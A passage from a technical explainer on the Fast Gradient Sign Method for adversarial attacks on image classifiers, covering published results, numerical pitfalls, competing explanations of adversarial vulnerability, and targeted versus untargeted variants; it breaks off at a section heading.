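| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms | over 4 s | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10 ms | over 2 s | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms | over 50 s | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms | over 7 s | 0.13 | 0.039 |

FGSM was at least 140 times as fast on every network, but its perturbations were three to five times as large. On the first network, the perturbation was as large as the image.

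Part of that gap comes from how the comparison was made. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so images that were easy to attack were changed far more than necessary. They also measured in L2. In the L∞ norm, the FGSM perturbations were about two to three times as large as those from their own attack, DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner instead searched for the smallest successful ε for each image. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, untargeted FGSM needed an average L∞ change of 0.004, about one grey level, and their own much slower attack needed the same to three decimal places. For an undefended ImageNet model, one gradient was evidently enough to find a nearly minimal change, at least by that measure.

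Searching over ε adds little time, because the gradient at the clean image does not depend on ε. Each new value of ε needs only another forward pass.

### The results of 2014

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy first applied the method to a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Because the sign step is exact for this model, no other attack within the same L∞ limit could have caused more errors.

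They then used the same ε to attack classifiers that distinguish all ten digits. A linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255, which is visible. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. The change is also about four times the average distortion per pixel from the L-BFGS attack on MNIST a year earlier, although nobody had tried to minimize this ε.

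On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. The preprocessed images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so this ε is about a fifth of a standard deviation and isn't comparable with an ε of 0.1 on the ordinary 0–1 scale.

Inkawhich's tutorial shows how a small convolutional network's accuracy on all 10,000 MNIST test images depends on ε.

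| ε (0–1 scale) | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% |
| 0.15 | 77.9% |
| 0.2 | 55.8% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% |

At ε = 0.25 the error rate is 67.5%, well below the 89.4% reported in 2014, so the earlier figure applies to one network and not to MNIST classifiers in general. Inkawhich writes that the perturbations start to become evident at ε = 0.15.

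### The panda

The most famous adversarial example comes from the same 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical.

According to the caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. One grey level is 1/255 (0.0039) if the converted values run from 0 to 1, and 2/255 (0.0078) if they run from −1 to 1. The second is closer to 0.007, so ε was probably about one grey level, rather than the 1.8 levels it would be on a 0–1 scale.

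In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a later article on misconceptions about the subject, Goodfellow explains that he and his colleagues changed the 32-bit numbers fed to the network, and that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit picture used for publication. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also notes that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store the change. These accounts don't quite match the caption, which describes a change of one full level, because a change that large would survive rounding to whole numbers. If the accounts are right, the attacker has to pass the numbers straight to the network, because saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would erase the change.

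### Where the computation goes wrong

FGSM can fail on a vulnerable network when rounding makes the computed gradient zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to the error terms in the input gradient, which are p_y − 1 for the correct class y and p_i for each wrong class. When p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, so all the error terms are tiny. In exact arithmetic, their size would not matter, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. But in 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17. The correct class's error term is then zero, so the correct logit no longer affects the direction of the attack. If the lead exceeds about 100, the other probabilities also round to 0. FGSM then returns the clean image, and the evaluation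 counts the network as robust on that image.

Carlini and Wagner found zero gradients in networks trained by defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities given by a first. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax restores the gradient without changing any label. This change made the L-BFGS attack work again, but FGSM still failed, and they could not explain why.

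Croce and Hein used the same division to attack a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. The division made an iterative version of the sign attack, which had been ineffective against this defence, much stronger. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) derives a scaling factor intended to minimise these rounding errors, and reports stronger attacks with it than with cross-entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

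Individual zeros in the gradient are less serious. FGSM leaves a pixel value unchanged if its gradient is zero, under the usual convention that sign(0) = 0, which *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) states explicitly. According to the linear approximation, this loses nothing if the gradient is truly zero, but if the zero comes from rounding, the attack leaves part of its perturbation budget unused. Counting the zeros, as Croce and Hein did, gives some warning of this problem before anyone reports a network as robust.

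Preprocessing causes another common error. Inkawhich's tutorial subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel value and divides the result by 0.3081 before passing the image to the network. To perturb an image, the tutorial undoes this scaling, adds the perturbation, clips to the range 0 to 1, and applies the scaling again. Adding ε = 0.1 to the scaled values instead would change the original pixel values by only 0.031. Clipping the scaled values to the range 0 to 1 would be worse, because it would turn the black background grey and reduce white strokes to less than half their brightness, and the network might then fail for reasons unrelated to the gradient.

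The equivalent tutorial for the TensorFlow library, *Adversarial example using FGSM*, scales the image to run from −1 to 1 before adding ε, and clips to that range. The code is consistent, but its ε of 0.1 equals 0.05 on the 0–1 scale used in the PyTorch tutorial.

Increasing ε doesn't always make a failed attack succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not make the network misclassify every image, even with a very large ε. The gradient describes how the loss changes near the clean image, so a long step in the direction it gives may produce an image that the network still labels correctly.

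## Why one step works: the linear explanation and its critics

FGSM can only work if the gradient at the clean image still roughly predicts how the loss changes at the end of the step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that it does, because neural networks are close to linear around most images. They also claimed that this linearity is why adversarial examples exist. Later experiments support their explanation of why one step is enough, at least for small budgets. The second claim has held up less well, because some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples and some networks have them for other reasons.

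### Many small changes, one large sum

A sign step can raise the output of a linear unit, which adds up its weighted inputs, by ε‖w‖₁, just as it lowered the score in the four-pixel example. For n inputs, that is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any input is still ε, but the rise in the output grows with the number of inputs. With m = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.39 for a digit of 784 pixels and 75 for a colour photograph of 150,528 values.

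Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image discards them. A linear unit can't, because it responds only to the weighted sum of its inputs. They call this "accidental steganography", in which the unit picks up whatever signal best matches its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

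Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel. If the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin, the change in the output averages zero. For weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, m is σ√(2/π), and the comparison is:

- sign step: εσn√(2/π)
- random signs (standard deviation): εσ√n
- ratio: √(2n/π)

The ratio is about 22 for the digit and 310 for the photograph. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw in 2013, that heavy noise harmed digit classifiers less than much fainter adversarial changes did. It also suggests that training on noisy images should give little protection, since noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested this with maxout networks. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, compared with 86.2% for one trained with a random +ε or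 −ε added to each pixel and 90.4% for one trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε.

### How straight is a deep network?

A deep network as a whole is not linear, but designers favour nearly linear parts because they make the network easier to train. Maxout units and units that replace negative numbers with zero are piecewise linear. Even the older sigmoid units, whose curve flattens at both ends, work best when most of their inputs fall in the nearly straight middle section.

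To see how linearly a maxout network responds, Goodfellow and his co-authors moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten logits as ε changed. The logits followed straight lines with occasional bends, and the wrong labels held over wide, unbroken ranges of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the "pockets" conjecture, under which a slightly longer step should leave the pocket again. On the linear view, any direction that broadly agrees with the gradient will work if the step is long enough, which would also help to explain why different models make the same mistakes.

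The plot covers one image and one network. FGSM's high success rates on other models are better evidence that models usually stay close to linear over a long enough range for one step to work. On ImageNet, though, the error rate it causes levels off as ε grows, so the linear approximation eventually fails.

If linearity causes adversarial examples, a much less linear model, such as a radial basis function (RBF) network, should behave differently. Each RBF unit responds most strongly at one point and more weakly with distance from it in every direction, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves further in one direction. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. On 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, it never gave any digit a probability above one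 half, while the maxout network did for 98.35% of them and a linear softmax classifier for 59.8%.

So the RBF network was often wrong, but seldom with high confidence. It was also a poor classifier, since its units respond to little that isn't near their centres. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that resisted the attack had a high error even on its training images. They concluded that models which are easy to train are also vulnerable to attack.

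"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two other explanations, and the results counted against both. The first is that a classifier is fooled because it learns only how to separate digits, not what a digit looks like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, should then resist the attack. But one such model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), had an error of 0.88% on clean digits and 97.5% on FGSM digits at ε = 0.25. The second is that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over several. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, still had an error of 91.1% when the attack was designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it was designed against only one member.

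Neither remedy worked, at least at this rather large budget. But that doesn't establish linearity as the cause, because any weakness the twelve networks share would give the same result, including one that comes from the training images.

### Are larger images easier to attack?

The εmn argument seems to imply that larger images are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that it ignores the unit's ordinary output, w·x, which also grows with n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The attacker then has to overcome a larger score, and the ratio of the perturbation's effect to that score stays the same.

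They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbation needed to get 99% of test digits misclassified had an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues correct another gap in Goodfellow's argument, which assumes that the average weight magnitude stays the same as the number of inputs n grows. Training usually starts from random weights with variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps a layer's outputs on the same scale for any n. The average magnitude then shrinks as 1/√n, so the effect of the sign step grows as √n instead of n.

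For a single unit with weights of variance exactly 1/n, the rise is ε√(2n/π). At ε = 0.01, this is 0.22 for the digit and 3.1 for the photograph. If the pixel values have mean zero and variance 1, the output before the attack has a standard deviation of 1 for both image sizes, so Tanay and Griffin's objection doesn't hold for an untrained unit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n rule for a wide class of untrained feedforward networks, including convolutional ones, regardless of how their layers are arranged.

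To test whether the effect survives training, they also enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size, all with the same number of weights. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. The L1 norm of the input gradient, which determines the approximate rise in loss from an FGSM step of a given size, still grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it.

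This appears to contradict the SVM result, since both groups enlarged images without adding real detail. I think the difference in training most likely explains it. A classifier that first averaged each block of copied pixels would be exactly as robust as it was on the small images, because the average of several changes of at most ε is itself at most ε. Regularised training brought the SVM close to that solution, but ordinary training did not do the same for the networks. Strong adversarial training moved the networks towards it, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe the effect as if the network first shrank the images back to their original size. More pixels give the attacker more terms to add up, but whether the sum is large enough to change the classification depends on the weights learned in training.

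The same experiments provide good evidence that a single gradient contains most of the information an attacker needs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and attacked them with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels. The average size of a network's input gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. Penalising large gradients during training also protected against iterative attacks about as well as training on those attacks did. If the loss curved much within this budget, the gradient at the clean image would be a worse predictor. However, the budget is only about a sixth of the commonly used 8 grey levels.

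### A linear classifier with nothing to attack

Linearity and many inputs are not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, since Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear classifier of large images that has none. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separates the classes perfectly, giving weights near zero to the left half and equal weights to the right.

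Suppose each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has a weight of 1. A black half scores 0, a white half scores 5,000, and the boundary is at 2,500. A sign step of size ε moves the score by 5,000ε, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5, which turns the half-image mid-grey. A person would also call that picture halfway between the classes. Using more pixels would increase the change in score and the distance to the boundary by the same factor.

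The example is artificial, as they admit, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient to produce adversarial examples. They also doubt that the attack on logistic regression, which Goodfellow and his co-authors used as their main linear example, is closely related to the attack on the panda image. The change to the digits is plainly visible and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while the change to the panda is invisible and looks like noise.

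Their own explanation is based on the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt towards a direction in which the images barely vary and still classify almost all of them as before. The tilted boundary lies close to the data, so a small step in that direction can cross it. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points, but the distance from the boundary to a point one unit along the first axis falls from 0.99 to 0.16.

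Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of a boundary to overfitting. They trained linear SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, and measured the angle between each SVM and a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. The angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker regularisation than that, the SVMs overfitted, and the changes needed to fool them became fainter and began to look like noise, much as they do for deep networks.

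One of their results doesn't fit this answer well. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, a well-regularised SVM classified test digits slightly better than it had without rescaling, yet its angle was about 86°, larger than that of any of the seven. A classifier can evidently tilt a long way without losing accuracy on new images, so "overfitting" describes the tilt poorly.

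### Features that people don't see

Alternatively, the tilt may be useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With the two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit it to fool the classifier.

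A small calculation shows why training would pick up such features. Suppose feature A averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each. Feature B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.0025. Both are Gaussian and independent. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, while a classifier that uses only A is right 84% of the time. But a typical input from the first class scores 1 + 4 = 5, so lowering both features by 0.13 takes off 5.3 and changes the classification. For the classifier that uses only A, the same input would have to move by more than 1. Feature B is a direction of low variance, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, and here the most accurate boundary tilts towards it.

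To find out whether real images contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class other than by looking at the picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another.
3. Alter the image very slightly so that the classifier gives it the target label.
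4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier on these images and labels, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

Under a fixed rule that maps cats to deer, the set contains pictures of cats labelled "deer" and none labelled "cat" that show one. A network that learned from the visible content would get almost every test image wrong. These are the accuracies on clean test images:

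| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The tiny changes therefore carried information about the real classes that the new network could use on unaltered images.

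Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that part of the accuracy may come from faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class in the alterations. He attributes at least 23.5% of an accuracy of 88% to such traces in the version with random targets. This leakage is a weaker objection to the version with a fixed rule, where the visible content of every image points to the wrong answer.

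In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the brittle features instead. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same response in a robust network's last hidden layer, then gave it the training image's label. Ordinary training on these new images produced a partly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At ε = 3 on the 0–255 scale, their classifier's robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on ordinary images and 83.2% after adversarial training. At ε = 8, it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

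Researchers disagree about that last gap. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took it as a sign that robust features alone are not enough to make a model robust. They think instead that brittle features had returned, because the successful attacks on the new network mostly changed features that other networks trained in the same way also used. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that filtering might fail because many non-robust features respond to small patterns that are entangled with robust ones.

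### Some adversarial examples are bugs after all

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples with no useful features in them. His attack alters an image so that one CIFAR-10 network gives the target label while ten other networks, trained from different seeds, still give the correct one. At ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, it fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but a freshly trained network gave the target label only 0.8% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, using a fixed rule to relabel the images. A new network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly. One trained on his examples classified only 2.5% correctly, and had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

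Nakkiran also devised a problem without brittle features. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1, a little noise, and 10% of the labels flipped. A linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18, a common deep network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the flipped ones. A change of 0.01 then switched its answer on almost every test image, although the network had been robust after a single pass through the data. The more flexible model is therefore much more fragile than the linear one, which is the reverse of what one would expect from Goodfellow and his co-authors' explanation. It is also a clear case of the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described.

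Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They noted that the examples from which the new network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks, as their account would predict. Nakkiran also objects to their definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, he says, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data, so every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues concede something similar in the original paper, but argue that a network could not have learned to classify clean images from features of that artificial kind. That seems right, and it means their case depends more on the relabelling experiment than on the definition.

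How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the general form of the repeated attack, and ran the altered images through four more copies of the network trained from different seeds. They counted an image as a bug of the attacked network if the copies' average output barely changed. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of the successful attacks at ε = 3, 14.5% at ε = 5 and 0.2% at ε = 8. The method assumes that copies trained from different seeds rely on much the same features, which Crawford and colleagues say may not hold for every architecture.

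The bugs lie in places where the loss curves sharply. When Crawford and colleagues made examples by Nakkiran's method and applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the target label after the same treatment. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flatter regions of the loss, cut the share of bugs at ε = 3 to 16.2%. But the smallest L∞ change that altered the features stayed at 0.013 on the 0–1 scale, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The linear explanation does not predict sharp curvature, so it explains these bugs poorly. A single long step also seems unlikely to produce one, although the experiments used iterative attacks and not FGSM.

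### Too many features for the space

None of this explains why a network's response to one feature should depend on thousands of faint, seemingly unrelated pixel changes. Two papers from 2025 propose superposition as the reason, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features in a two-dimensional layer can't all be at right angles to each other. If they point 120° apart, increasing one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. This interference does little harm with real data as long as few features are active together, but an attacker can activate many at once.

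The arithmetic is the same as in the original argument. If n other features overlap with the target by c on average, changing each by ε in the right direction shifts the target's reading by εcn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses this to argue that perturbations look like noise because the attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

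Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in synthetic settings where they could control the amount of superposition. Superposition was enough to make the models vulnerable, and the perturbations that PGD found aligned with those they had calculated from the overlaps. Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would help explain transfer. The other paper covers experiments on a ResNet-18 as well as toy models, and concludes that superposition is "at least one causal factor".

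That conclusion is suitably modest, since a synthetic model can establish that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but not how much of an ImageNet classifier's vulnerability comes from it. Superposition is also not necessary, because FGSM works against logistic regression, which has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

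## Untargeted and targeted versions of the one-step attack

FGSM, as described so far, is an untargeted attack: it succeeds if the model gives any wrong class. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class, t, changes the label in the formula and reverses the sign of the step:

- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The untargeted step increases the loss for the correct class y. The targeted step, like the L-BFGS attack, decreases the loss for the target class t, J(x, t) = −log p(t|x), so its update has a minus sign in front of the gradient term instead of a plus sign. The rest of the computation is the same.

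Papers use the name "fast gradient sign" for different formulas. Carlini and Wagner define the method with a target label and a minus sign, so a success rate for "FGSM" can mean either how often the attack causes any misclassification or how often it produces the target label.

The exact form of the loss matters less. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses log(1 − p(y|x)) instead of cross-entropy for the untargeted step. Both functions rise whenever p(y|x) falls, so their gradients point in the same direction and have the same signs, apart from rounding errors.

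### What each step does to a softmax classifier

The input gradient of a single-layer softmax classifier, given earlier pixel by pixel, has a compact form. With w_k for the weight vector of class k, the gradient of the loss for any label y is

∇ₓJ(x, y) = Σₖ p_k w_k − w_y

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the untargeted direction can be written as the sum of p_k(w_k − w_y) over the wrong classes. Each term points from the true class towards one wrong class and is weighted by that class's probability. The targeted direction is w_t − Σₖ p_k w_k, which points from the model's current mixture of classes towards the target alone. With only two classes, both formulas give the same step because there is only one wrong class to move towards.

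The untargeted and targeted attacks can differ with only three classes. Suppose an image has two pixels, the weights are w_A = (1, 1), w_B = (1, −1) and w_C = (−2, 1), and the model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true class is A. The gradient of the loss for each class is the probability-weighted average of the weight vectors, (0.7, 0.4), minus that class's weight vector.

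| | Untargeted | Towards B | Towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (−0.3, −0.6) | (−0.3, 1.4) | (2.7, −0.6) |
| Change to the pixels | (−ε, −ε) | (+ε, −ε) | (−ε, +ε) |
| Change in logit A | −2ε | 0 | 0 |
| Change in logit B | 0 | +2ε | −2ε |
| Change in logit C | +ε | −3ε | +3ε |
| Probabilities of A, B, C at ε = 0.4 | 0.375, 0.417, 0.208 | 0.462, 0.514, 0.023 | 0.562, 0.126, 0.311 |

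The untargeted step lowers A's logit and leaves B's unchanged, so the label changes to B, which had the next-highest logit. The step towards B changes the label at the same ε, about 0.35, because both steps reduce the gap between A and B by 2ε. The steps differ in the first pixel, which has no effect on that gap. The untargeted step darkens this pixel, which favours C, while the step towards B brightens it, which has the opposite effect.

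Reaching C takes a longer step. C starts further behind A, and although the targeted step closes that gap faster, C overtakes A only when ε exceeds about 0.60. At ε = 0.4 the attack has tripled C's probability and still failed. (These values of ε are large because the image has only two pixels to contribute.)

### Which label to use

The original FGSM uses the true label, but an attacker who doesn't know it can use the model's prediction instead. The two labels differ only when the model already misclassifies the image. In that case, moving away from the predicted class may correct the error, whereas moving away from the true class tends to preserve it. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend the predicted label for testing defences, because a model trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation.

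For a targeted step, the attacker can choose the target class at random. Carlini and Wagner chose only from the incorrect classes. If the true class were included, it would be the target for about one in ten CIFAR-10 images, and the attack would help the classifier on those images. Liu and colleagues instead chose each image's target by hand, picking a class very different in meaning from the true one.

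The other common choice is the least-likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in their paper on adversarial examples in the physical world, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often cause only minor errors. The ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 are distinct enough that any error is substantial, but among ImageNet's thousand classes, an untargeted attack often just swaps one breed of sled dog for another. This follows from the softmax gradient, since a similar breed usually has the highest probability among the wrong classes and so has the smallest gap to close, as B did in the example. The least-likely class is usually very different from the true one, so an attack that reaches it might make the model label a dog as an airplane.

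Kurakin and colleagues first used this target in an attack with repeated steps, and then in a one-step version that they call "step l.l.". The 2016 blog post *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* points out that any other label could replace the least-likely class in the formula, and that a real attacker would probably want a specific one, such as the identity of a particular person in a face-recognition system.

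### Variants of the single step

The appendix to the large-scale paper by Kurakin and colleagues lists several more one-step attacks. One uses no label at all. It increases the entropy of the model's output,

H = −Σₖ p_k log p_k

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. In the three-class example, the gradient of H is about (−0.42, −0.18), so the signs are the same as for the untargeted step. At ε = 0.4 the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06, close to the maximum of log 3, or 1.10. An attacker who wants a confident mistake gains little from this method, since its goal is an undecided model.

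Kurakin and colleagues also suggest maximising the cross-entropy between the model's full set of output probabilities before and after the change. This method doesn't need the true label either. However, at the clean image the two outputs are identical and the gradient of this cross-entropy is zero, so the attacker has to compute the gradient at a point slightly away from the image.

Two other variants keep the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. One is the L2 step derived earlier, and the other divides the gradient by its L∞ norm instead. For the untargeted gradient (−0.3, −0.6), the L∞ version changes the pixels by −0.5ε and −ε. Under the linear approximation, this raises the loss by 0.75ε, compared with 0.9ε for the sign step, because only the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude changes by the full ε.

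The L2 version raises the loss by 0.67ε in this example, but the difference between it and the sign version is far greater on a real image, because the L2 version's ε limits the length of the whole perturbation. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. If ε is 16 on the 0–255 scale, the sign step moves nearly every value by 16 grey levels, while the L2 step with the same ε produces a root-mean-square change of only 0.03. A fair comparison needs perturbations of equal size, so Liu and colleagues matched their root-mean-square change.

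In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy mention another single-step attack, which treats the image as a vector and rotates it by a small angle towards the gradient. They found that it also reliably produced adversarial examples.

### Turning noise into a chosen class

The same 2014 paper contains an early one-step attack with a target, though it starts from noise and not from a photograph. Other researchers had shown that networks could confidently recognise objects in meaningless pictures, which they produced by simulated evolution over tens of thousands of generations. Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed a much faster way to get such a picture for any class i:

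1. Draw an image of Gaussian noise, x.
2. Add ε∇ₓp(i|x), the gradient of the probability of class i multiplied by ε.
3. If the model does not recognise class i, start again with new noise.

The gradient of p(i|x) points in the same direction as the gradient of log p(i|x), so this is the targeted step without the sign function. The caption to the paper's sample pictures describes a sign step instead, which leaves some doubt about which version produced the results.

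A single attempt succeeded 75.3% of the time on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, averaged over the ten classes. Every attempt succeeded for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were the hardest class, at 24.7%, so an attacker would need about four attempts on average.

The success with trucks shows how much the gradient contributed. Without a gradient step, the network assigned more than half of the probability to a single class for 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. It classified about half of these images as frogs and none as trucks or airplanes.

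Starting from noise is easier than attacking a photograph because there is no appearance to preserve, so the attacker has no reason to keep ε small. The attacker can also discard any sample that fails. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned that the success rate might fall on datasets with more classes, because a step meant to raise one class's score becomes more likely to accidentally raise another's.

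### Any error, or the chosen one

A targeted attack can count as successful if the model gives any wrong class, or only if it gives the target. Liu and colleagues report both "accuracy", the share of altered images still classified correctly, and "matching rate", the share classified as the target. Random noise gave a matching rate of 0% on all five of their ImageNet networks.

The best-known results for the one-step least-likely attack measure only errors. Kurakin and colleagues ran the attack against an undefended Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

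| ε (0–255 scale) | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 78.4% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 55.1% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 57.2% |

The attack counts as a success here if the model gives any wrong answer, whether that is the target or, for a picture of a dog, another breed. The error rate of 69–73% is slightly higher than the 63–69% that Kurakin and colleagues report for ordinary FGSM with ε from 2 to 32. Aiming at an unlikely class therefore causes errors at least as often as moving away from the true one. But the true class stayed among the model's top five choices for more than half of the images, so many of the wrong answers were probably classes similar to the true one.

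Carlini and Wagner measured how often the targeted one-step attack succeeds. They searched over ε and counted an attack as successful if any value, however large, produced the target label. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly.

| Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest class (ImageNet: any error) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
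| Random wrong class | 42% | 51% | 2% |
| Hardest class (ImageNet: least-likely) | 0% | 1% | 0% |

With ten classes, one step reached a random target about half the time. With a thousand classes it almost never did, although it could always cause some error. The 0% for the least-likely class is harder to interpret, because Carlini and Wagner also say they approximated the hardest case on ImageNet by trying 100 random classes. If the 0% refers to the hardest of those, it follows almost automatically from the 2% success rate for random targets, so the random-target result is safer to quote.

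Other attacks could produce these targeted errors on the same network. Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack reached every random target on ImageNet with an average L∞ change of 0.006 on the 0–1 scale, or about 1.5 grey levels. The few one-step successes needed an average of 0.064, or about 16 grey levels. Simply repeating the targeted step with a fresh gradient each time reached 99% of the targets.

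### Why a single step misses its target

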